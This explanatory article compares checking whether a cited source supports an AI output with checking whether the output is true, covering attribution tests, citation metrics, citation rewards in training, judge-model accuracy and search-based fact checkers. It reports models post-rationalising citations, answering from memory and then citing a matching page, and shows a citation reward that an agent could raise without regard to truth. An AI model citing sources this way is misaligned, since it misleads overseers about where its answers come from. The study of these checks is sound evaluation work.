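# Provenance checking and truth checking of AI outputs

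## What is the difference between checking a source and checking the truth?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and research assistants, write fluent prose that is sometimes wrong, and they sometimes attach references that do not back what they have written. Anyone who has to decide whether to rely on that prose can examine it in two ways. A provenance check establishes whether the source offered for a claim exists and backs it, whatever the truth of the claim. A truth check establishes whether the claim is true, whatever source comes with it. ("Provenance" also names the records that show where an image or a file came from, which is a separate subject.)

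Suppose a chatbot tells a visitor that a museum opens at ten and links to the museum's web page. The visitor can check the provenance of the claim by opening the page and looking for the opening time. She can check its truth by phoning the museum or going there at ten. The two checks will usually agree, because museums mostly keep their pages up to date. But the provenance check requires only the page and someone who can read it, while the truth check requires a way to find out the opening time without relying on the page.

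*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, treats checking a source and checking the truth as "two separable questions" and calls them attribution and factuality. Other work uses these terms more loosely. *Nomad* (2026), which presents a system for autonomous exploration and discovery, scores the system's reports on "factuality" by giving a second language model only a claim and the text of its cited source, and having it rate how well the text supports the claim. A false claim copied accurately from its source would get full marks. This is a provenance check despite its name, so a reader who sees a high factuality score has to look up which test produced it.

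### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formally defines what it means for a source to support a claim. A statement *s* is attributable to *P*, the passage or passages the system offers as its source, if a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The statement must be understandable on its own once the time of speaking is known. The hearer is an ordinary speaker of the language who has no private knowledge of the system and affirms the sentence "with a chosen level of confidence", so whoever runs the test decides how strict to make it.

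Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a conversation about George Harrison. A user asks for his first solo album, and the system answers that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user asks how old he was at the time, and the system answers that he was 25. The source, a Wikipedia paragraph, gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release, but not his age. A reader has to subtract 1943 from 1968 and notice that his birthday falls before November. Rashkin and colleagues count the answer as attributable, so a source supports what a reader can plainly work out from it as well as what it states word for word.

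The evaluator cannot test the words "he was 25 years old" on their own, because they don't specify who "he" is or which year is meant. The evaluator first uses the conversation to expand them into a full statement, "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out." Some answers can't be expanded this way. If the system had replied "the band was The Beatles" when nobody had mentioned a band, there would be no clear statement to test, and the answer would fail before anyone opened the source. The human study followed the same order. Five annotators judged each example, first deciding without the source whether they understood the answer, then checking whether the source supported all of the information. A misleading phrase, missing context or one slightly altered detail was enough for a "no".

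Checking an output against its source still requires some judgement. For example, a passage gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a system reports that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept it a reader must already know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues list this among the cases that are hard to assess, because background knowledge varies from person to person.

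None of this tests whether the answer is true. If the paragraph had misprinted Harrison's year of birth as 1941, the answer "27" would pass and the correct answer would fail. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid absolute judgements of factuality and leave the quality of the source to other measures. An evaluator would need those measures alongside theirs to say anything about truth.

### From the existence of a source to the truth of a claim

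A citation can go wrong at several points, and the questions fall into a rough order, from the easiest to settle to the hardest.

| Question | Which check it belongs to | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Provenance check | The model invents a title or a link |
| Is it relevant? | Provenance check, as a first filter | The page is about another subject |
| Does it support the claim? | Provenance check, at its core | The page is on the subject but has a different figure |
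| Did the model use it? | Provenance check in a wide sense; reading the source cannot settle it | The model answers from memory and finds a matching page afterwards |
| Is the source reliable? | Neither check alone; it connects the two | The page repeats a rumour |
| Is the claim true? | Truth check | The world is otherwise |

Invented references are the crudest failure. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe them in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* as relatively easy to spot and common in systems that could not search for documents, such as early versions of ChatGPT.

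Relevance and support are hard to keep apart. Relevance means only that the source is about the same subject as the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested the two separately with several judge models, which are language models that score another model's output, either to evaluate it or to supply the reward in training. For support, the judges had to look for the specific facts, numbers and dates in the page, and to give zero if the page contradicted or lacked them. But the instructions for relevance included whether the page provides "supporting information for the claims", which is close to the support question. This overlap was the most frequent cause of disagreement about relevance. The judges split over pages that had the right topic but the wrong facts. The instructions for support also describe the judge as an "expert fact-checker evaluating factual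 accuracy", although it receives only a claim and a page.

Reading a cited document cannot show whether the model used it to produce the answer. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a system that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and has two documents available, one stating that Berlin is the capital and one praising its night-life. If the system took its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the answer came from training and the system then looked for a document that agreed, the output is identical, but the citation is what they call post-rationalised. A system that merely matched the word "Berlin" might cite the night-life document, which also fails to support the answer. Under their definition, a citation is faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal influence on the statement.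 Testing for that influence requires an experiment on the model. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised.

Rewarding a model for true answers does not seem to fix this. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) examined three search agents trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably correct answers, which is in effect a truth check during training. (In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a model fetches documents and writes its answer with them in view.) The study compared each agent with the model it started from on four datasets. In eleven of the twelve comparisons, the change in post-rationalisation was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and in the other the trained agent post-rationalised more, by 3 points. The margins of error were several points on most of the datasets, so the study could have missed a modest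 improvement. Still, a large one would have been surprising, because nothing in the training objective concerned whether the cited passage had produced the sentence.

Checks tend to omit the reliability of the source altogether. Ding and colleagues found no benchmark that covers every step from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source. This omission matters because a passage that backs a claim is a reason to believe it only to the extent that such passages are usually right.

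### Where the two checks disagree

Support and truth are separate properties, so a claim can have both, either one alone, or neither. In each of the four cells below, the chatbot has told the visitor that the museum opens at ten.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | The linked page lists ten as the opening time, and the doors open at ten. | The linked page lists ten, but the museum moved to eleven last month and nobody updated the page. |
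| **The source does not support it** | The doors open at ten, but the linked page covers only ticket prices. | The doors open at eleven, and the linked page covers only ticket prices. |

Claims in the top row pass a provenance check, and claims in the left-hand column pass a truth check. The two checks give different results for the false claim that the outdated page supports well and for the true claim that cites the ticket page.

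A false alarm is a sound claim that a check flags, and a miss is a bad claim that a check lets through. These terms are clearer than "false positive", because "positive" means a good claim in some papers and an error in others. Some of these errors are slips, as when a judge model overlooks the opening time at the foot of a page. Others occur when the check works correctly but doesn't test what the overseer cares about. For example, an overseer who cares about truth but runs only a provenance check will get a miss from the outdated page and a false alarm from the ticket page, even if the check is done correctly.

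### Wikipedia and "verifiability, not truth"

Wikipedia's editors had to choose between the two checks long before chatbots cited sources. The site's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to trace material to a reliable published source. An editor who is certain that something is true must still find a publication that contains it. Quotations, and anything that others are likely to challenge, need a citation to a source that "directly supports" the text, meaning that the information is explicitly present in the source. On its face, this requirement is stricter than the test of Rashkin and colleagues, which lets the hearer do some arithmetic. The policy also considers whether the source is reliable, which their test does not. For years the policy included the summary "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth", which later moved to a footnote.

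In *Wikipedia and the Meaning of Truth* (MIT Technology Review, 2008), the computer scientist Simson Garfinkel dates the policy to August 2003 and uses the case of Jaron Lanier to explain its logic and its drawback. Lanier, a computer scientist and writer, had made one short experimental film in the 1990s, and his Wikipedia entry called him a film director. He kept removing the description, and other people kept restoring it, usually within a day. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the editors could not tell whether the person changing the entry was Lanier or a vandal. Then the website Edge published an essay in which Lanier complained about the description, and the editors accepted the same correction because they could now cite a published source.

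Timothy Messer-Kruse, a historian who studies the Haymarket affair of 1886, tried to correct Wikipedia's article on it. His correction contradicted most of a large literature, whose last published bibliography lists 1,530 titles. He asked how a minority source could ever prevail, even with the facts on its side. According to Messer-Kruse, quoted in The Dish's *Wikipedia Is Not Truth* (2012), an editor replied that if most of the sources taken as reliable repeat a flawed account, "Wikipedia will echo that".

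The slogan divided the editors too. In October 2011 they debated a new wording, and Wikipedia's *verifiability rfc* records some of their comments. One editor supported the change because colleagues had been reading the phrase in ways the policy did not intend. Another called it "the single most idiotic thing about Wikipedia" and wanted veracity among the site's founding principles. An explanatory essay, Wikipedia's *Verifiable but not false*, takes a middle position. It distinguishes text that is "true to its sources" from text that is "true to the facts", and holds that editors should not repeat a known falsehood even if five reliable newspapers printed it before later reports corrected it. This adds a truth check that can exclude a sourced statement, but only when somebody already knows the statement is false. The essay notes that spotting false text often takes expertise in the subject.

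Tkacz (2012) argues in *The Truth of Wikipedia* that Wikipedia did not give up on truth, though both admirers and critics of the rule assume it did. Under the companion policy on neutrality, editors will not write "Jesus was resurrected", but they may write that most Christians believe he was. They then have to get that second statement right, and they have elaborate procedures for doing so. In Tkacz's reading, the concern with truth has moved to a different statement. The same holds for the provenance check on an AI system's output. "According to *P*, *s*" is itself either true or false, but checking it means asking about a document instead of the world.

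### When the overseer knows less than the system

Checking the source instead of the truth is most attractive to someone who cannot check the truth. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot easily judge, such as a long computer program or a literature review in a field the supervisor never studied. Wikipedia's editors were in a similar position with Lanier. They could not assess him as a contributor, so they asked for something they could inspect.

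How much easier it is to check a claim against a source than to check whether the claim is true depends on the source. In the study by Rashkin and colleagues, annotators could flag an item if its source took expert knowledge to understand, and flagged items were excluded from the scores. The results therefore describe sources that trained non-specialists could understand. Wallat and colleagues raise the same difficulty for law and medicine, where the retrieved documents are so complex that checking an answer against them may require a nuanced understanding of the documents.

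## How does a provenance check work?

Rashkin and colleagues had people read every answer and its source. Few overseers can do that for a long report with hundreds of citations, so many current checks use software instead. Ordinary programs handle the steps that follow fixed rules, and a judge model handles those that require reading. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for deep research agents, which search many web pages and write long reports with citations. The system splits a report into claims, pairs each claim with its citations and fetches the sources. It then tests whether each link opens and whether the page is relevant and supports the claim.

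### The steps in order

A program does the splitting and pairing mechanically. It first removes blocks of code, because brackets in code can look like citations. It then finds the citations, which may be numbers, footnotes or links, and cuts the text into sentences. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also assigns it to the uncited sentences before it, because language models often put one reference after several related claims.

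Somebody still has to choose these rules, and the choice affects the results. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) give the example of a sentence about cups made of glass or plastic, with one source cited after "glass" and another after "plastic". The sentence contains two claims, and neither source has to support both. They also point out that a citation after two statements may cover both or only the second. Onweller and colleagues' program always treats it as covering both. If the writer meant only the second, the program checks the first statement against a source the writer didn't cite for it, which may raise a false alarm.

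Fetching the page and testing the link are mechanical too. The link scores 1 if it returns readable content and 0 if it doesn't. A link can score 0 because the page is gone, the page is behind a paywall, the site blocks automated visitors or the connection timed out. A failed link is therefore weak evidence that the model invented the source. Pages also change, so the same check can give a different result a month later.

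Once the program has the text, the judge model checks it for relevance and support. For relevance, the model receives the claim and up to 5,000 characters of the page, and decides whether they concern the same topic. A long page could fail just because it reaches the topic late. For support, the model gives 1 if the source backs the details of the claim and 0 otherwise. A page can get a 0 because it contradicts the claim, which gives the overseer a reason to doubt the claim, or because it doesn't mention the fact, which gives her no information either way.

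A judge (or a person) has much less to search through when a system cites single sentences instead of paragraphs or whole documents. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence. The cited unit was a whole document in 43% of the papers, a paragraph in 40%, and a single sentence in only 12%.

### An example from calculus

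*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* gives an example of a source that is relevant to a claim but doesn't support it. A report describes the Taylor series, which mathematicians use to approximate a function near a point, as "a finite sum of terms" and cites an online OpenStax calculus textbook. The textbook passes the relevance test because it covers Taylor series, but it fails the support test because it defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum.

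This claim is also false, so a truth check would reject it too. A judge model could reach the correct verdict using calculus learned in training, without reading the textbook, so the verdict alone does not show which check the judge performed. The benchmark that contains this example covers 25 subjects, from beekeeping to Shakespeare's comedies, to reduce the influence of the judge's prior knowledge. A source containing an error, like the misprinted birth year in the George Harrison example, would distinguish the two checks more clearly.

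### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures summarise the many verdicts that a report yields. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany. Liu and colleagues defined both in April 2023 for human annotators, who applied the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues. A month later, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE, presented in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Later work adopted both measures.

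Each measure detects a problem that the other misses. An answer that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall, because the right page would be among them, but very low precision. An answer with one well-cited sentence and nine uncited ones has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. Recall also depends on which sentences need a source. Liu and colleagues include every statement about the external world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

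ALCE replaces the annotators with a natural language inference model, which decides whether one text entails another. Write φ(*P*, *s*) = 1 if the passages *P* entail the sentence *s*, and 0 if they don't. To compute recall, the program joins all the passages cited for a sentence, each about 100 words long, and gives the sentence 1 if φ = 1 for the joined text. It then averages over the sentences. To compute precision, the program tries removing each citation. A citation *c* from the set *C* is irrelevant if both of these hold:

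- φ(*c*, *s*) = 0, so the passage does not support the sentence alone;
- φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1, so the other passages support the sentence without it.

A citation scores 1 if it is not irrelevant and its sentence has a recall of 1. Otherwise it scores 0.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that credits cycling with better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol. If one source covers only the heart and another covers only cholesterol, the ALCE rule counts both as good citations, because the sentence needs both for full support. If a third source that covers both benefits is added, the first two become irrelevant under the rule, although each still supports half of the sentence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks partial support.

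Later papers use the same names for different tests. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examines ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of scientific questions whose citation precision counts a partly supporting source as a success. In the training method described next, "precision" measures only relevance. Precision scores from different papers may therefore measure very different things.

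### The check as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If part of the score comes from a provenance check, the model learns to produce citations that pass it. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) used such a reward, alongside scores for content and format, to train an open deep research agent with eight billion parameters.

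Their system gives every search result an identifier and stores its text as a snippet. The agent marks each cited claim and names the identifiers behind it, so the program doesn't have to guess how far a citation reaches. The reward has these parts:

- **Valid citations, *V*:** the share of distinct cited identifiers that match a stored snippet, or 0 if the answer cites nothing.
- **Support, *r*:** 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. An uncited claim gets 0 if the judge model decides that it needed a citation and 1 if it didn't.
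- **Relevance, *p*:** 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. An uncited claim gets 1.
- **Score for the claim, *f*:** 2*rp* / (*r* + *p*), or 0 if *r* and *p* are both 0.

The citation reward is 0.6 × (the average of *f*) + 0.4 × *V*. Shao and colleagues call *r* recall and *p* precision.

Here is an invented answer about a museum.

| Sentence | What it cites | *r* | *p* | *f* |
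|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opens at ten. | A snippet that lists ten, and an identifier that doesn't exist | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adults pay €12 and children enter free. | A snippet with the adult price only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The museum closes at six. | A snippet that lists five | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Here is how to plan your visit. | Nothing, and it needs nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average of *f* is 0.67. Three of the four identifiers exist, so *V* is 0.75. The reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.70. It would rise to 0.80 if the agent deleted the sentence about closing time along with its citation, and to 0.85 if the agent corrected "six" to "five". The calculation doesn't use the actual opening hours, so the agent would earn the same reward if the page were outdated.

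The relevance term has little effect in this formula. When *r* is 0, *f* is 0 whatever the value of *p*. When *r* is above 0, the snippets support at least part of the claim, so a consistent judge will also mark them as relevant. In practice, the term only raises the score for partial support from 0.5 to 0.67. Because the judge reads all the snippets for a claim together, a useless citation beside a good one doesn't lower the score, though ALCE's removal test would detect it.

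*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapted this reward. It kept the 0.6 and 0.4 weights but made the second part also depend on three mechanical measures: whether the cited claims are more than trivial fragments, how evenly the citations are spread through the answer, and whether there are at least six of them. Its instructions to the judge count a claim as "fully supported" if "most information in the statement" comes from the snippet, so a claim with one wrong detail could receive full marks. Under the stricter wording of Rashkin and colleagues' rules, one slightly altered detail was enough to fail a claim.

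It is unclear how much the citation reward contributed to DR Tulu. Shao and colleagues turned it off after 650 of 4,000 training steps, because it had stopped improving the agent and its many calls to a judge model slowed training. Citation performance later dropped, and they turned the reward back on for the last 650 steps. In a separate comparison, they split one training run into versions with and without the reward, and the two performed comparably. The drop in citation performance suggests that an agent can get worse at citing over a long run without the reward, but one run cannot establish the cause.

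### How reliable are judge models?

Relevance and support scores depend on the judge's accuracy. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* tested eight judge models on 624 claim-citation pairs from one long report. The researchers had altered about 60% of the report's claims using 19 methods, such as changing a date, swapping cause and effect or crediting the wrong person. Six models labelled every pair for relevance and support. A human then reviewed all 1,248 labels and settled the 378 on which the six models disagreed. According to the final labels, 79.3% of the sources were relevant and only 18.4% supported their claims. The researchers kept the support rate low to make the test hard, so it doesn't measure how often deployed systems cite correctly.

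The study reports two measures of accuracy. F1 combines the share of a judge's passes that were correct with the share of good citations that it passed. It has the same form as the score *f* above, but here it is applied to the judge. Cohen's kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement with the labels and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

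| Judge model | Cost per decision (cheapest = 1) | Relevance: F1 | Relevance: kappa | Support: F1 | Support: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
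| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |

Measured by kappa, all eight models did better on support than on relevance. Their F1 scores make relevance look easier, partly because of the proportion of good pairs in each test. Since 79.3% of the sources were relevant, a judge that passed every pair would get an F1 of 0.885 on relevance, higher than six of the eight models, but a kappa of 0. The same judge would get an F1 of only 0.31 on support.

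More expensive models were not reliably better judges. GPT-5-mini led on relevance at about a twenty-third of the price of Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence intervals of all eight models overlapped on support, and the study treats them as indistinguishable. This is a cautious test, because all eight judged the same pairs and a direct comparison might still separate some of them. The two leaders, GPT-5-mini on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on support, were also among the six models that produced the initial labels, which may have helped them. On the cases the human settled, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell behind GPT-5.4-mini on support.

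F1 also hides which kind of mistake a judge makes. The study calls a bad citation that the judge accepts a "false positive". In the terms used here that is a miss, and the study's "false negative" is a false alarm. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B have similar F1 scores on support, but the published rates imply very different errors:

| Judge model | False alarms, out of 115 good citations | Misses, out of 509 bad citations |
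|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 | 12 |

The study concludes that the main problem on support is strictness, because the judges caught between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of alteration, but rejected many good citations. This describes GPT-OSS-120B well, but not GPT-5.4-mini on this test, where bad citations outnumbered good ones by more than four to one and a 14% miss rate produced 71 misses. On relevance, all eight judges were too strict, passing between 42.9% and 72.0% of pairs when 79.3% should have passed. These tendencies matter most in training, where a lenient judge rewards bad citations and a strict one may teach a model to cite less by withholding reward from good ones.

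Other comparisons with human readers differ on whether judge models are too lenient or too strict. Hwang and colleagues had experts and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assess the same claims. The experts and the model agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim and 75% of the time on whether a given citation supported it, and the model was usually more lenient. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 was stricter than the human. It flagged 12 of 102 claims that one annotator considered supported, apparently because it was instructed to look for overstatement.

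Shorter sources may make the task easier. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested a judge model on 70 claims, each paired with a verbatim quotation instead of a whole page. Two annotators agreed with the judge on 91.4% and 88.6% of the pairs, about as often as they agreed with each other (91.4%). Whenever the judge disagreed with an annotator, it gave the lower rating. The study did not test the judge on the same claims with full pages, so it can't show how much of the agreement came from the short quotations.

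An overseer could correct more of these mistakes if the judge's output included its reasoning. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a small support checker to match parts of the claim to parts of the source, explain each step and name the type of error, such as an exaggerated number or a swapped name. A person can then check the relevant passage without searching the whole source. On the ClearFacts benchmark, the checker scored an F1 of 69.0, close to GPT-4o-mini's 69.8 but below the 81.2 of MiniCheck-7B, a larger checker that answers only yes or no. Yuan and colleagues attribute MiniCheck's higher score to training data, since it was trained on 57,000 examples and their checker on about 5,000.

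## How does a truth check work?

A provenance check starts from a document that the AI system has already named, but whoever runs a truth check must first find something to compare the claim with. This may be an answer that somebody wrote down beforehand, evidence from a search, or the result of testing the claim directly.

### Comparing an answer with a stored one

Short factual questions are the easiest to grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) presents SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions with one stored answer each. A judge model compares each response with the stored answer, so it needs no knowledge of the subject, and marks the response correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the stored answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout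 Weghorst" counts as incorrect because half of it contradicts the stored answer, while "I don't know" counts as not attempted. Scorers can therefore penalise wrong guesses more heavily than abstentions. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with only two of the grades.

Two people looked up each stored answer online. The first wrote a question and an answer and linked to a page that supported the answer. The second answered the question without seeing the first answer. The question was kept only if the two answers matched and their sources came from at least two websites. The test therefore measures whether a model's answers match what two people found online. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

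Wei and colleagues then had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. They found real faults in 28 of them and estimated an error rate of about 3%. For some of the faulty questions, reputable sources disagreed. History.com and Wikipedia, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Other questions had two right answers.

In a later clean-up, *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) first removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, which left 1,218 questions. They then dropped 101 for ambiguity or conflicting sources and another 44 because the sources for a number did not agree to within 5%. These made up 12% of the questions, four times the earlier estimate. Part of the difference probably comes from the selection of the 1,218, which favoured questions that leading models had been marked as getting wrong. A question with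 a wrong stored answer looks hard because correct answers to it are marked wrong. The team also replaced some exact numbers with ranges. For example, any longitude between 33.7586 and 33.8022 is now accepted for Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi.

Stored answers are less dependable when the questions are difficult even for specialists. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used set of 2,500 such questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review all 2,500, with AI models as a cross-check. The reviewers kept 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some of the faults were only in wording or notation, so these figures don't show that most answers were wrong. Where a question or its answer did contain an error, repairing it raised the accuracy of eight models by an average of 30 to 40 percentage points.

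A stored answer can also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks were out of date by July 2025. One benchmark still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that answered "India" was marked wrong. These percentages are approximate, because an automated search supplied the current answers and human reviewers judged about 90% of a sample to be accurate. SimpleQA avoids most of this problem by excluding questions whose answers change, but this leaves out many things people want to know, such as when a museum opens.

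### Splitting a text and searching for evidence

Nobody has stored answers for every statement in a long biography or research report. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, handled long texts by splitting them into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and comparing every statement with Wikipedia. If *A* is the list of statements in a text and *C* is the chosen body of sources, the score is:

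(number of statements in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of statements in *A*)

They applied this to biographies of 183 people. ChatGPT scored 58% and PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web, scored 71%. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so they also built an automated version. Its best variants came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but this compares totals, so a false alarm can cancel out a miss.

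SAFE, a system from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone, discards statements that are irrelevant to the question, runs up to five searches on each of the rest and has a language model judge the results. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared SAFE and FActScore with the majority view of three human annotators on 786 statements from biographies. SAFE agreed with the annotators 84.5% of the time and FActScore 70.0%. SAFE cost $0.49 and took nearly 29 minutes per biography. The paper's own system, BAFE, consults Wikipedia first and searches Google only for statements that Wikipedia doesn't support. It reached 89.3% agreement and cost $0.07 and took about seven minutes per biography. The annotators could use the whole internet, so these figures measure agreement with people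 who were also searching for sources.

### One claim from start to finish

Zhao and colleagues give an example of how much the checker has to decide. A model writes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed the film *The Devil's Advocate*.

**Splitting.** The checker isolates the statement "Taylor Hackford directed the film" and replaces "the film" with its title so that the statement can be searched for. Language models do this fairly well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted statements and found that one distorted the original and 13 still needed context. The model had missed three statements.

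**Deciding what to check.** The statement is about a film, but the user asked about Flaherty, so a relevance filter like SAFE's might discard it unchecked. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), SAFE's successor VeriScore was designed to avoid this loss by extracting every verifiable claim and leaving out only what no source could settle, such as opinions. Vaguely worded claims can still escape this check.

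**Choosing sources.** The verdict on a claim can depend on which page is checked, even within one encyclopedia. FActScore looks only at the Wikipedia page about the subject. Flaherty's page doesn't name the film's director, so FActScore wrongly flags the claim that Hackford directed it, which the film's own page confirms.

**Settling conflicts.** Suppose that a search also returns two fan pages that name a different director. A simple count would go two to one against Hackford. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoVer*, propose a more careful rule. A language model labels each piece of evidence as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, and scores it from 0 to 1 on four qualities: how directly it addresses the claim, whether names, dates and places match, how reliable the source is and how much factual content it has. The average of the four is the weight *q*. The program then compares two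 sums:

- *A*(support) = the sum of *q* over the supporting evidence
- *A*(refute) = the sum of *q* over the refuting evidence

A claim counts as supported if the weights of the evidence for it add up to more than the weights of the evidence against it. Otherwise, including in a tie, it counts as refuted. If the film's page supports the claim with a weight of 0.9 and two fan pages contradict it with weights of 0.4 each, the claim is supported by 0.9 to 0.8. A third fan page with the same error and weight would reverse the result, at 1.2 to 0.9. The scoring is meant to give little weight to text that only repeats a rumour, but the model scores each item separately and may not detect that a confidently worded text is a copy.

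If a claim passes, CoVer reads the best evidence two more times. If that evidence is insufficient, CoVer labels the claim "refuted", so the label can mean either that the sources contradict the claim or that they don't settle it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 33,686 posts from the social network X on which users had written conflicting notes. CoVer was right 86.0% of the time, but a program that labeled every post "refuted" would have been right 81% of the time. CoVer's balanced accuracy, which gives refuted and non-refuted posts equal weight, was 64.5%, where 50% is chance. The correct labels came from users' ratings of the notes.

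### How accurate are the newer checkers?

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) compares several generations of search-based checkers. The results below are for FaStFact-Bench, a human-labeled dataset not used for training. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a checker can't do well by giving every claim the same verdict. The last column gives the share of unsupported claims that each checker judged supported.

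| Checker | Searches per text | Macro-F1 | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47% |
| SAFE (2024) | 106.9 | 62.1 | 66% |
| VeriScore (2024) | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50% |
| FIRE (2025) | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48% |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer (2026) | 3.1 | 74.1 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72.2 | 42% |

EAVer groups related claims, searches only when it is unsure about a group, and reuses what it finds. It performed best while using about a fifth as many searches as the earlier system that searched least, but it still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher macro-F1 than all five older systems without searching. The table compares whole systems, so weaker models inside the older ones may explain part of Claude's lead over them.

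Research reports are harder to check than biographies, because the evidence for one sentence may be spread over a whole paper. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 claims from reports by deep research agents. SAFE judged 55.9% of them correctly and FIRE 58.5%. By the paper's counts, roughly 59% of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have done as well. SAFE's main error was rejecting supported claims. It rejected 59% of them, because these older systems tend to answer "unsupported" when a search finds nothing useful.

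Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for documents, looks in each one for answers to detailed follow-up questions, and repeats the process if the evidence is too thin. It was right 83.4% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 version cost $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%.

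Correct labels for this test were hard to obtain. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to judge reports in their own fields and hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Since 120 of these claims contained planted errors, rejecting every hidden claim would have scored 84%. The specialists then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three AI checkers in turn, revising their labels when the evidence persuaded them, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Two of the three checkers were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so the final labels may favour it. DeepFact-Eval had no part in labelling SciFact, an older dataset of biomedical claims, and its verdicts matched the labels there 84.6% of the time.

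### Why a search-based truth check is also a source check

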